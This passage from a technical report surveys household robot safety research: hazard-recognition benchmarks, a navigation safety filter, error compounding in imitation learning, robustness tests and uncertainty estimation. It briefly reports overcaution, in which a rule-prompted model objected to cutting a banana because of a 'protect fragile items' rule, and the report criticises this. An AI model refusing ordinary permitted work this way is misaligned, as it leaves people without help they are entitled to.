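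Another part uses images. The researchers took ordinary frames from videos of homes and offices, had a model propose a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and had an image generator paint it in. This produces pictures of dangerous scenes without putting anyone in danger. One flaw, which the researchers point out, is that a model could often judge the instruction without looking at the picture, as with "grab the chainsaw and swing it around". They therefore collected 159 more instructions by hand, such as "Place finger under this", that can't be judged without the picture.

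On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people's answers 89.7% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 90.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% across the whole benchmark.

Sermanet and colleagues also tried adding written rules, which they call a constitution, to the model's prompt. Their headline result is 84.3% for a list of 128 rules, but this averages ordinary use with a trial in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad. In ordinary use, the same list scored 87.7%, about four points better than no rules. Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics scored 85.1%. Part of this small gain may come from the wording of the question, because a model with rules was asked whether an instruction broke them, while a model without rules was asked more vaguely whether it was undesirable.

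Rules can also make a model too cautious. In a live video demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana with a knife because one of its rules was to protect fragile items. The rule was reasonable, but the model applied it without common sense.

The newer version, ASIMOV-2.0, goes beyond yes-or-no questions. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, wrote 319 text scenarios, generated 287 short videos and paired 164 images with limits on what a robot can do. In one text scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likeliest injury and its severity, then judge what a proposed action would do to the risk. The main results for text and images, from September 2025, were:

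| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury | Text | 92.3% correct, averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge whether the risk is highly severe | Text | 88.7% correct, same average |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | Text | 74% correct for top models |
| Judge the severity after the action | Text | 66% correct for top models |
| Point only to objects the robot may handle | Images | 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the limit |

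Scores were lower on the tasks closest to what a robot has to do. Always giving the most common answer, that the action changes nothing, would have scored 38% on judging actions, so 74% shows real understanding but still leaves many errors. In the image task, the model might learn that its arms can't lift more than 20 kilograms and then have to point to things it can pick up. Even one point placed on a forbidden object counted as a violation.

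Models recognised risks less accurately in videos than in text. Accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, by 40% for GPT-5, and by less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jindal and colleagues also measured whether models could find the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.75 seconds on average, which is accurate enough when a toddler is walking towards a staircase but of little use when a cup is already tipping.

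The test is probably easier than a real home because it leaves out text scenarios on which human raters disagreed, which are common in homes. Many robots will also need small, fast models, which generally did worse on the test. GPT-5-mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the injury.

Training can help. Jindal and colleagues gave a Gemini robotics model 200 extra examples that taught it to list the objects in an image and check each against the limit before answering. The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the other major models. But they made those examples with the same method as the test, so the result doesn't show how much the training would help with other kinds of hazards.

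Newer models have probably improved on these figures. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) call Google DeepMind's July 2026 model its safest yet. They report that it beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people, but give no percentages. Google DeepMind also built the ASIMOV tests, so an outside evaluation would be useful. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) doubt the format of such tests, arguing in *EmbodiSafety* that rule-following and binary judgements don't adequately measure whether a model understands a hazard. They offer 1,092 tasks based on single moments and 540 based on longer sequences.

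### From camera image to safe route

A correct answer protects people only if it changes how the robot moves. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that connects the robot's answers to its movement, for robots that drive or walk around. CORE starts without a map of the building or a list of local rules, and has three stages.

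In the first stage, a model that processes both images and text takes the camera image and outputs short rules about places. Each rule pairs an object with one of four relations: on, near, around or between. A wet-floor sign might produce "around the sign: unsafe", and a row of traffic cones "between the cones: unsafe".

In the second stage, other software finds these objects in the image and uses depth measurements to mark safe and unsafe areas on a floor grid with cells 20 centimetres wide. CORE counts the votes for each cell across successive images and treats the cell as safe if at least half are for safe.

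The third stage is a control barrier function, a standard tool from physical safety. Let *h* be the robot's distance in metres from the edge of the safe area. CORE allows *h* to shrink by at most 0.25*h* per second. The robot may approach the edge at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.4 metres away, so it slows down before it reaches the edge. Among the commands within this limit, CORE picks the one closest to the ordinary controller's command.

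Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 trials in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of them, the ordinary controller headed for somewhere it shouldn't go, such as a zone marked off by cones. CORE prevented 93.3% of these violations and let the robot finish 96.6% of the safe tasks. A version that wrote its rules before seeing the building prevented only 16.6%. Plain obstacle avoidance prevented none, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks in which avoiding obstacles was not enough.

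They then ran 30 trials in a lab with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The success rate was 86.6% for both safe and unsafe tasks. The samples are small, and each set of 30 trials consists of six tasks repeated five times.

The third stage caused no failures in either set of trials. Once the unsafe area is correctly placed on the grid, keeping a slow robot out of it is a well-understood calculation. All the errors came from the earlier stages, where CORE misread the scene. In simulation, the model sometimes recognised a hazard only in later images, too late to help. In the lab, it was once too strict and blocked a safe route, and the other failures came from misidentified objects or misplaced boundaries.

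Slow processing adds to the problem. In a separate test, the model took 4.1 seconds per image, long enough for a robot moving at half a metre per second to travel about two metres. A smaller version took 2.2 seconds, but its accuracy on unsafe areas was 67%, compared with 85% for the larger model.

CORE also comes with a calculated guarantee that 90% of journeys will be safe. The calculation depends on how reliably the model detects unsafe areas, which Ravichandran and colleagues estimated from 100 images of their own test environments. The guarantee would not hold in a building where the model misreads more scenes. CORE's rules cover only where the robot may go, so they can't include "don't lift the lamp while its cord is round the pitcher" or "don't use that cloth until you've checked it".

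### Whether knowing about a danger changes what the robot does

There is a good case for relying on pretraining, because the web is full of warnings about allergies, hot stoves and wet floors. A pretrained model can use this knowledge in a new building without anyone having to demonstrate it with a robot. It might be able to identify which of the 19,900 pairs are dangerous without anyone listing them. CORE shows that this knowledge can guide a robot through places it has no map of. Tsai and colleagues describe experiments in which a safety filter based on the meaning of objects made a robot arm move differently with a cup of water than with a dry sponge.

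But written questions leave out much of the work of recognizing a hazard. A question that mentions a freshly mopped hallway and missing signs includes the relevant facts and omits everything else in the school. A robot has to pick out those facts itself, while doing another task and without being asked about danger. This could explain the lower scores on video, but so could poor video understanding in general.

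Knowledge in the pretrained model may also fail to influence the robot's actions. *ShieldVLA* (2026) points out that existing VLA training aims only at performing the task and includes no mechanism to enforce safety. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot can produce a plausible plan and then act against it.

*VLSA* (2025) gives some evidence from a simple hazard, obstacles on a simulated table. One VLA, π0.5, avoided collisions in fewer than 19% of trials, and another, OpenVLA-OFT, in about 15% at best. Adding a separate safety layer that adjusted the robot's movements raised the figure to between 69% and 78%. A model pretrained on web images could probably have named many of these obstacles, but the experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show whether the models failed to recognize the obstacles or recognized them but failed to avoid them. The results still suggest that developers shouldn't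 rely on pretraining alone to produce careful movement.

Some newer tests come closer to assessing how a robot acts. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. It tests the model's decisions but not the robot's subsequent movements, which can still go wrong.

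*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores a robot's movements using recordings from existing benchmarks. It has eight groups of safety limits, but its standard checks don't include the signals needed to score heat damage, spilled liquid or closeness to people. A robot could therefore spill hot tea on someone's hand and still pass, provided it broke none of the other limits.

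## How well policies work in unfamiliar settings

A robot can recognise every hazard in an unfamiliar kitchen and still spill the tea because its policy moves the arm badly there. Theory explains how small errors build up over a task, but researchers have to measure how often policies fail in new settings. Most measurements so far come from simulation.

### How small errors grow

The standard result comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which points out that each movement a robot makes affects what its camera sees next. The robot's test cases therefore don't come from the same source as its training cases, although engineers usually assume they do when they treat imitation as an ordinary prediction problem.

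Suppose a task has *T* steps, and at each step, in situations that demonstrators reached, the policy has a probability *e* of choosing a different action from the demonstrator's. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The chance that the first error comes at step *t* is *e*(1 − *e*)ᵗ⁻¹, because the policy must get all the earlier steps right. In the worst case, as in the earlier estimate for the tea robot, the policy never recovers, so it gets *T* − *t* + 1 steps wrong.

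Adding this up over all *t* gives the expected number of wrong steps. The chance of a first error at any step is at most *e*, so the total is at most *e* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2. This bound grows roughly with the square of the task's length, and people usually quote it as "of order *eT*²".

For *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, this limit is 50.5 wrong steps, and the exact sum is about 37. If the robot recovered immediately after each error, the average would be *eT* = 1 wrong step. A policy that matches the demonstrator 99% of the time in situations the demonstrator reached could therefore get more than a third of its steps wrong. Testing it on held-out demonstrations wouldn't reveal the problem, because they also contain only such situations.

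One remedy is to train the policy on the situations its own actions lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method for this called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes it, control passes between the expert and the current policy while a computer records the situations that arise. The expert then labels each situation with the right action. The developer adds these examples to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats the process.

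For the tea robot, an operator would take images in which tea is already slopping over the rim and label each with the movement that steadies the cup. The error rate *e* now applies to situations the policy itself creates, so it still holds after a mistake. If each mistake adds at most *u* wrong steps, the expected total number of wrong steps is about *ueT*. With *u* = 5, that is 5 wrong steps instead of 37, and doubling the length of the task only doubles the total. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods.

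The guarantee holds only if mistakes are recoverable, a condition that *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) states in its version of the theorem. After a robot smashes a cup of tea, for example, an expert can't label the image with a movement that would undo the damage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, methods that consult an expert during training can't improve on plain imitation. DAgger also takes up a lot of the expert's time, and some later variants reduce this by having the robot ask for help only when it needs it.

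*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the total error of plain imitation can grow linearly, rather than quadratically, with the length of the task. This requires a training objective that heavily penalises giving the demonstrator's action a low probability, and a network that can represent the demonstrator's behaviour. The quadratic bound is therefore a worst case and doesn't predict how a particular robot will do.

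All these results assume that the robot works in the setting its data came from. An unfamiliar kitchen can raise *e*. If *e* rises from 0.001 to 0.005, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error falls from 90% to 61%. A small rise in *e* can therefore cause a large drop in success, especially on long tasks.

### Results by type of change

Researchers usually test this by changing one feature of a simulated scene at a time. The LIBERO-plus benchmark has 10,030 altered versions of standard simulated tasks. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares its own policy's scores with published scores for other policies. The policies below were trained only on the original tasks, and the figures are success rates in per cent.

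| What changes | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Leap-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.4 | 97.1 | 96.3 |
| Camera view | 13.8 | 56.4 | 77.2 |
| Robot | 6.0 | 31.9 | 68.4 |
| Wording | 58.8 | 79.5 | 70.2 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 53.5 |
| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 55.6 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 82.6 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 67.7 |
| All altered tasks | 53.6 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The scores in the top row come from separate tests with different procedures, so the size of each drop is approximate. Even so, all three policies succeed on nearly all of the original tasks but fail on at least 30% of the altered ones.

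No type of change is reliably easy or hard for policies to handle. Different lighting lowers π0's performance by about 9 percentage points and Leap-VLA's by 43, while a different camera view lowers π0's performance far more than lighting does. Developers therefore have to test the particular policy they plan to use, even if they have read that VLAs cope well with lighting.

How a paper reports a drop in success rate also matters. Under different lighting, π0's success rate falls from 94.4% to 85.0%, a drop of 9.4 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms. But its failure rate rises from 5.6% to 15.0%, so it fails almost three times as often. For safety, the change in failure rate is usually more useful.

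These policies were trained and tested in the same simulator. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) instead took policies trained on recordings of real robots and tested them in a detailed simulator. On two simple tasks, including putting a banana in a bowl, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 100% of rollouts under dim, bright, coloured or shadowy light. It succeeded in 85% when they moved the external camera, but only 60% when they moved the camera on the robot's wrist. Knocking the wrist camera out of position could therefore reduce success more than changing the lighting.

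Across all 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of rollouts with the standard instructions and 15.3% with vaguer ones, a relative drop of 45%. Most people's instructions at home are probably closer to the vaguer ones.

Some rollouts that were scored as successes included mistakes. In one, the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake. That mistake with the orange was harmless, but a robot that threw away somebody's medicine while tidying up would get the same score.

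### Robustness from ignoring the instruction

A policy can score just as well after a change because it never used the information that changed. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) report an apparent example in *Colosseum V2*. They compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller model without large-scale pretraining, on 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms. They trained both models on 100 demonstrations per task in unaltered scenes, then ran 200 rollouts for each combination of task and change.

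Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores the text of its instructions. When they reworded instructions without changing the meaning, its success rate fell by less than 1% on average. But it also did about as well with no instruction, with random English words, and with the instruction for a different task, so the small drop doesn't show that it understands language. ACT can probably still do the tasks because the objects in each scene show what the task is.

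By contrast, π0.5 did use the instruction, so it did worse when the wording changed. On the two-armed tasks, rewording cut its success rate by 63.6% in relative terms. The paper also gives this drop as 24.0%, apparently meaning percentage points. The two figures agree if the starting rate was about 38%, which is plausible because some of the averages leave out tasks on which the policy rarely succeeded in the first place.

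When π0.5 was given the instruction for a different task, its success rate on the original task fell by 87.8%. A good policy should show a large drop here, because a robot that follows the new instruction fails the original task. ACT's score stayed steady, which is worrying. A robot with such a policy that has learned to carry tea may carry it even when its owner says "leave the cup where it is".

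On the two-armed tasks, ACT also had the higher success rate in unaltered scenes, 44.5% compared with 12.6%. A developer who looked only at success rates and at how little rewording the instructions affected them would choose ACT, even though it seems to ignore the instructions.

π0.5 had a similar problem on the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, for which Yang, Shen and colleagues also report scores. It succeeded 95.8% of the time when instructions were reworded, but only 0.8% of the time when they asked for a different task in the same scene, such as putting the wine bottle on the stove instead of the rack. The policy may have learned a movement for each scene and made little use of the words. Since rewording strongly affected π0.5 in Colosseum V2, this behaviour seems to depend on the training data as well as the model.

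Yang, Shen and colleagues also gave their policy instructions about objects that weren't in the scene. In nearly every rollout, it still moved objects, for example by grasping an unrelated plate or knocking over a bottle. They say the policy never learned to stay still because its training data contained only successful demonstrations, in which every instruction was possible.

The researchers then added 240 examples in which the instruction didn't fit the scene and the right action was to do nothing. Afterwards, the robot moved in about 41% of video frames when given a mismatched instruction. Further training to describe the scene and judge whether the instruction fitted it reduced this to 0%, and the policy still completed all 20 trials of possible tasks. The test covers one policy and one benchmark, but it suggests that developers can teach a robot to do nothing in at least some situations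 where acting would be a mistake.

### Moved and swapped objects

People move things around in their homes every day, and some policies handle this badly. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 one demonstration of each of ten simulated tasks and then let it practise by trial and error. Practice brought the success rate to 88.7% on five of the tasks, but the rate fell to 0% on all five when they swapped the starting positions of two objects.

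The altered scenes contained familiar objects in a new arrangement, so a detector that looked only for unknown objects would have flagged nothing. The error could be dangerous, since a robot that reaches for where the sugar used to be may grab a hot teapot.

The 0% result is better evidence about narrow training than about generalist policies as a group, because the policy was trained on only one demonstration of each task. With so little variation, "reach for the teapot" and "reach for this spot on the table" can fit the data equally well.

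However, policies with ordinary training also struggle with moved objects. In LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 succeeded in 96.0% of rollouts when the testers changed the objects but only 20.8% when they swapped the objects' positions. Two other VLAs, π0 and OpenVLA, scored above 90% on changed objects and 0% on swapped positions.

Kowshik and colleagues found that new shapes mattered mainly when they required a new kind of grasp. After practice, the policy put a bowl in a drawer 98.7% of the time, and still managed 90.7% with a differently shaped bowl. On two tasks of putting groceries in a basket, new shapes cut the success rate from 99.3% to 2.7% and from 82.7% to 2.0%. Changes of colour, texture and wording lowered success much less, which suggests that the policy recognised the altered objects better than it could handle them.

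### What an average can hide

A change can have an effect even when the average stays steady. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by running rollouts in pairs. The two rollouts in each pair had the same simulated kitchen, objects, starting positions and random numbers, and differed in only one feature, such as the brightness of the lights. They ran the GR00T N1.5 policy on four tasks, including rinsing a sink and washing lettuce.

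Without any change, the policy succeeded in 59 of 80 rollouts, or 73.8%. When the researchers dimmed the lights to 80% of normal, the success rate fell by only 1.2 percentage points. But the outcome differed in 13 of the 80 pairs of rollouts, with seven changing from success to failure and six from failure to success.

Some other results from the same tests were:

| Change | Drop in success (points) | Success to failure | Failure to success |
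|---|---|---|---|
| Lights at 80% | 1.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Lights at 40% | 2.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Camera turned by up to 2° | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Camera turned by up to 6° | 18.8 | 21 | 6 |
| Strong blur | 73.8 | 59 | 0 |

Long tasks can be sensitive to tiny differences, and almost any change to the images might affect the outcome of a borderline rollout. The pairs with different outcomes therefore don't necessarily show that dim light is a particular problem. Wang and colleagues warn against reading a change from failure to success as a sign that dimming helps. Still, the outcomes weren't close to random. If the rollouts had been independent, each with a 73.8% chance of success, about 31 of the 80 pairs would have differed.

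The seven new failures matter more to a robot's owner than the average does. They make up 12% of the 59 rollouts that succeeded in normal light. An owner who has seen the robot rinse the sink by day can't assume it will do so by lamplight, even if the manufacturer correctly reports that dimming has almost no effect on average success.

The failures also came at different stages of the task. Light blur and the 6° camera change each reduced success by 18.8 points, but 36% of the new failures under blur came before the robot had completed any stage, compared with 19% for the camera change. The timing could affect the hazard, because a robot that never picks up the pan leaves it where it was, while one that fails halfway through may leave it somewhere more dangerous.

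GR00T N1.5 was also tested on some of its best tasks. Wang and colleagues started with 16 household tasks covered by its training and kept the four on which it succeeded in at least 12 of 20 unaltered rollouts. Among the tasks they excluded, the policy failed all 10 attempts to get the toasted bread and packed identical lunches only once in 10. For many household tasks, the main obstacle is still completing the task in familiar conditions.

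### From simulation to real robots

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of rollouts, but the results may not carry over to real robots. Morgan and colleagues checked this by training ACT on five of their tasks with a real arm and running 20 trials per task in each of seven conditions. Simulated success rates accounted for only about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49).

The simulator was better at predicting the relative effect of each change. When each score was expressed as a share of the success rate in unaltered conditions, the simulated and real results differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to help identify serious weaknesses, but not to certify that a robot fails less than 1% of the time.

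In a broader comparison, RoboLab ranks four policies in the same order as RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. But with only four policies, the rankings would match by chance about one time in 24, and a correct ranking doesn't mean that the success rates are right.

Both simulators also leave out much of what makes a kitchen difficult. Colosseum V2 uses rigid objects and doesn't fully model friction, and RoboLab has no cables, cloth or bags. Their results are therefore little help in predicting how the tea robot would brake on a mopped floor or carry a cup filled to the brim. Some developers instead evaluate policies inside a learned video model, whose accuracy is also uncertain.

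### What more varied training can do

There is good evidence that training on more varied data improves these results, though not for every kind of change. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 69.6% of the LIBERO-plus tasks after training only on the original tasks. A version that also trained on altered tasks reached 79.6%, and its success rate with changed camera views rose from 56.4% to 92.8%. But its success rate with changes to the robot fell slightly, from 31.9% to 30.3%.

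Training can also prepare a policy for changes in its own hardware. In one test, Yang, Shen and colleagues slowed the part of the model that interprets the scene, so that it updated every 2 seconds instead of every 0.2. The success rate fell from 97.5% to 61.4%. Including such delays in the training data raised it to 91.8%, and two further changes to the training raised it to 95.5%. The developers could easily create the right examples because they knew about this problem in advance.

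Practice can also widen the range of situations a policy can handle. When Kowshik and colleagues gradually increased the range of starting positions during practice, a policy given one demonstration did nearly as well as one given 50 under large shifts in position. On a real two-armed robot, five to six hours of practice raised the success rate at putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate from 27% to 80%, over 15 trials. A household robot might learn its owner's kitchen this way, but it would make mistakes as it learned, so the owner might not want it to practise with dangerous objects such as knives.

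The best-known test in real homes is reported in Physical Intelligence's *π0.5: a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization* (2025). The company took two-armed robots on wheeled bases into three homes absent from the training data and had them tidy kitchens and bedrooms, for example by putting dishes in a sink. In a separate experiment, it varied the number of places in the training data. With about 100 places, the policy did about as well as one trained on data from the test locations.

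This is strong evidence that a robot can work in a home it hasn't seen. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the scores gave partial credit for progress on a task and didn't measure harm, and three homes are a very small sample. Even if a robot had worked perfectly in three randomly chosen homes, we could say with 95% confidence only that it would fail in fewer than 63% of homes.

Lin and colleagues studied the value of variety more systematically in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 rollouts on real robots. They found that performance in new settings followed roughly a power law in the number of training environments and objects. The number of demonstrations mattered much less, because once a policy had enough from one environment, more from the same place added little. In one afternoon,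 four people collected enough varied data to train policies that succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in new environments with new objects.

More data also helps at a larger scale. In *WLA³*, Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) increased the data in one stage of training from 5,000 to 20,000 hours, and average success on six real-robot tasks rose from 57.6% to 81.9%. This result is about the amount of data rather than unfamiliar settings, but it shows no sign that policies have stopped improving with more data.

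### What the curves imply for rare cases

Under a power law, each doubling of the data removes the same share of the remaining failures. In Liu and colleagues' results, the failure rate fell from 42.4% to 18.1% over two doublings, so each doubling removed about a third of the failures. If this trend continued, reaching a 1% failure rate would take about 2.2 million hours of data, and 0.1% would take about 95 million.

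These figures are only an illustration, because two points can't establish a curve, and better models or better-chosen data could change its shape. But they show why fast progress from 60% to 80% success doesn't mean that 99.9% is close, and the one-in-a-million failure rate in the earlier example would be even further off.

Averages also provide little information about the rare situations that may matter most for safety. Suppose one home in 1,000 has an oxygen tube across the floor. A dataset from 100 randomly chosen homes would have about a 90% chance of including no such home, and a developer would need about 3,000 homes for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, a single example might not be enough, because it would have so little influence on training.

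A policy can sometimes handle a situation without having seen an example of that exact situation. One that has learned to drive around cables may also drive around an oxygen tube, and the results from new homes suggest that this kind of transfer is common. But the scaling curves can't show whether it happens for a particular hazard. If a policy went from always failing in one home in 1,000 to never failing there, its average success rate would rise by a tenth of a percentage point, far too little to detect in a few hundred trials.

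Perfect scores have the same weakness. On real robots, Leap-VLA completed all 50 trials on two of its seven tasks, but a policy that fails 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of completing all 50 trials on any one task. Developers can collect examples of rare hazards they know about, such as oxygen tubes, without waiting for them to turn up in random homes. For hazards nobody has thought of, they have to rely on the policy's ability to generalise or on the robot detecting during use that something is wrong.

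## Measuring uncertainty and unfamiliarity

A robot could avoid some accidents by stopping or asking for help when its policy is about to go wrong. To do this, it needs a score that rises when the policy becomes unreliable. Researchers build such scores to test whether the training data determine what the robot should do now, or whether the current input resembles the training data.

The answers can differ, because a policy may lift an unfamiliar mug without trouble and still have no reliable grasp for a familiar one.

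### A free choice or a gap in the data

Suppose the tea robot has to pass a vase in the middle of a corridor. If half the demonstrators went left and half went right, a well-trained policy gives each side a probability of 50%. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains however much data the developer collects. Here it is harmless because both sides are safe. If no demonstration included a vase, the policy's probabilities depend on arbitrary details of training, and a few demonstrations with vases could change them completely. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced with more data.

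The output of a single policy doesn't show which kind of uncertainty it reflects, since either kind can produce a 50/50 prediction. The usual solution is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. If the data are sufficient to determine the prediction, the models should agree.

Entropy puts numbers on this. The entropy *H* of a set of probabilities is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits and a 50/50 choice has 1 bit. For several models, average their probabilities and take the entropy of the result. This total splits exactly into two parts:

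*H*(average prediction) = average of *H*(each model's prediction) + *I*

The average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, *I*, measures epistemic uncertainty. It is the mutual information between the action and the model, or how much an observer who saw the action would learn about which model had chosen it. With two models at the vase, the results look like this:

| Model A goes left | Model B goes left | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement *I* (bits) |
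|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The top three rows have the same total entropy, so a robot that stopped whenever it was high would stop for all three. Only the disagreement shows that the robot can safely proceed in the top row. In the bottom row the models agree, but both could still be wrong.

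Robot movements are usually continuous numbers, and their variance splits in the same way. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) defines total variance as the average variance within each model plus the variance between the models' average actions. If two models each swerve 30 cm left or right with equal probability, all 900 cm² of variance is within the models. If one always swerves left and the other always right, all of it is between them.

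Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the robot's sensors. A camera often can't show whether a floor is slippery, so more images of floors won't settle how early the robot should brake. For a policy that only has cameras, that uncertainty is aleatoric. A sensor that measures wheel slip could remove much of it.

### Estimating uncertainty in a large policy

The simplest scores to compute use probabilities the policy already produces. Many VLAs choose each part of a movement from a fixed set of values and output a probability for every value, much as a language model does for words. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) describes two common scores, the negative logarithm of the chosen value's probability and the entropy of all the probabilities. These scores require almost no extra computation, but because they come from one network, they can't distinguish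 situations where several actions would work from situations missing from the training data.

A robot's confidence estimates may also be badly calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a policy as calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the trials for which it reports 80% confidence, and likewise for every other level. It finds that current vision-language-action models fall short of this, and proposes rescaling the confidence or combining the results for several wordings of the instruction.

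Many newer VLAs don't output such probabilities. They generate movements from random numbers, so running the policy twice on the same image gives two slightly different movements. A program can generate several movements and measure their spread. This needs only one policy, which can produce the samples in parallel. But as Lee and Har point out, every sample comes from the same network, so the spread mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. In the vase example, the spread would be large even though either side is fine.

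An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, and the disagreement between their outputs directly estimates epistemic uncertainty. Five networks take about five times as much training, storage and computation as one. Sinha and colleagues consider ensembles computationally infeasible at the scale of foundation models. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) notes that ensembles can also understate uncertainty, because their members often converge to similar functions.

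Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this during use, runs the same input through the network many times and compares the outputs. *When to ASK* (2026) uses the variance across these runs to measure epistemic uncertainty and their average entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training, but Lee and Har point out that it doesn't apply directly to VLAs pretrained without dropout. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) write in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* that its estimates are often poorly calibrated.

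### Disagreement between two flow-based policies

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make a very small ensemble useful. The method works on policies that use flow matching, a common way to generate action chunks. The policy starts with random numbers in place of movements and changes them in small steps (ten in these experiments) until they form a usable chunk. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and rate of change for every number.

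The score, called velocity-field disagreement (VFD), works as follows:

1. Fine-tune one pretrained policy twice on the same data, in a different random order each time. This gives two slightly different policies.
2. Draw random starting numbers and let one policy turn them into an action chunk.
3. At each of the ten steps, feed the same half-finished numbers to the other policy, and square the difference between the two velocities.
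4. Multiply each squared difference by *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the process already completed, and average over the steps.
5. Repeat with the other policy in the lead and with more random starts, then average everything.

The weights come from a theorem and make the sum approximate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average divergence between pairs of models is an approximate upper limit on the mutual information *I*. The weight is 0 at the start, where both policies have the same random numbers, and 9 at the last step. If the velocities differed equally at every step, the last step would contribute almost half the score.

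The vase example shows why comparing velocities helps. If both policies go left half the time and right the other half, their velocities match at every intermediate stage and the score is close to zero. A program that compared their finished movements would often pair a left turn with a right turn and report a large disagreement.

Römer and colleagues tested this on ten long household tasks in simulation. They measured each policy's uncertainty from the starting images and checked whether the policy succeeded more often on tasks where its uncertainty was lower. In the table, 1 means a perfect match in ranking and 0 means no relation. SmolVLA and X-VLA are VLAs, while FastWAM builds on a video model.

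| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Distance between finished movements | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Spread among one policy's samples | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

The best of the six alternatives came within 0.05 to 0.17 of VFD. The initial training data included demonstrations of three of the ten tasks, so some of this success may come from telling those three from the rest. That distinction is easy, and a score could do fairly well by making it alone. Keller and colleagues examined evaluations on the same ten tasks and found that they mostly reward recognising which tasks the training data cover. Such evaluations are a weak test of whether a score can pick out risky situations within one task, which a robot that carries tea every day would need.

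Using VFD to choose new training data gives better evidence that it measures missing knowledge. Römer and colleagues repeatedly collected demonstrations for tasks and starting positions with high VFD scores. After 150 demonstrations on a real robot arm, the average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% for the next best method. If the scores had mostly reflected free choices such as the vase, these extra demonstrations should have helped little.

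VFD also detected failures during rollouts with a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures.

On the real arm, computing VFD with two policies took 89 milliseconds per chunk, making each computation about one and a half times as long. Comparing the velocities at only one step, from one random start, took 32 milliseconds and lowered balanced accuracy from 73% to 70%. Adding random noise to the policy's weights, instead of training a second policy, gave 68%. Four policies gave 78% but made the computation two and a half times as long. A two-policy ensemble is therefore fast enough to use on this hardware, though it doubles the fine-tuning.

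### Distance from the training data

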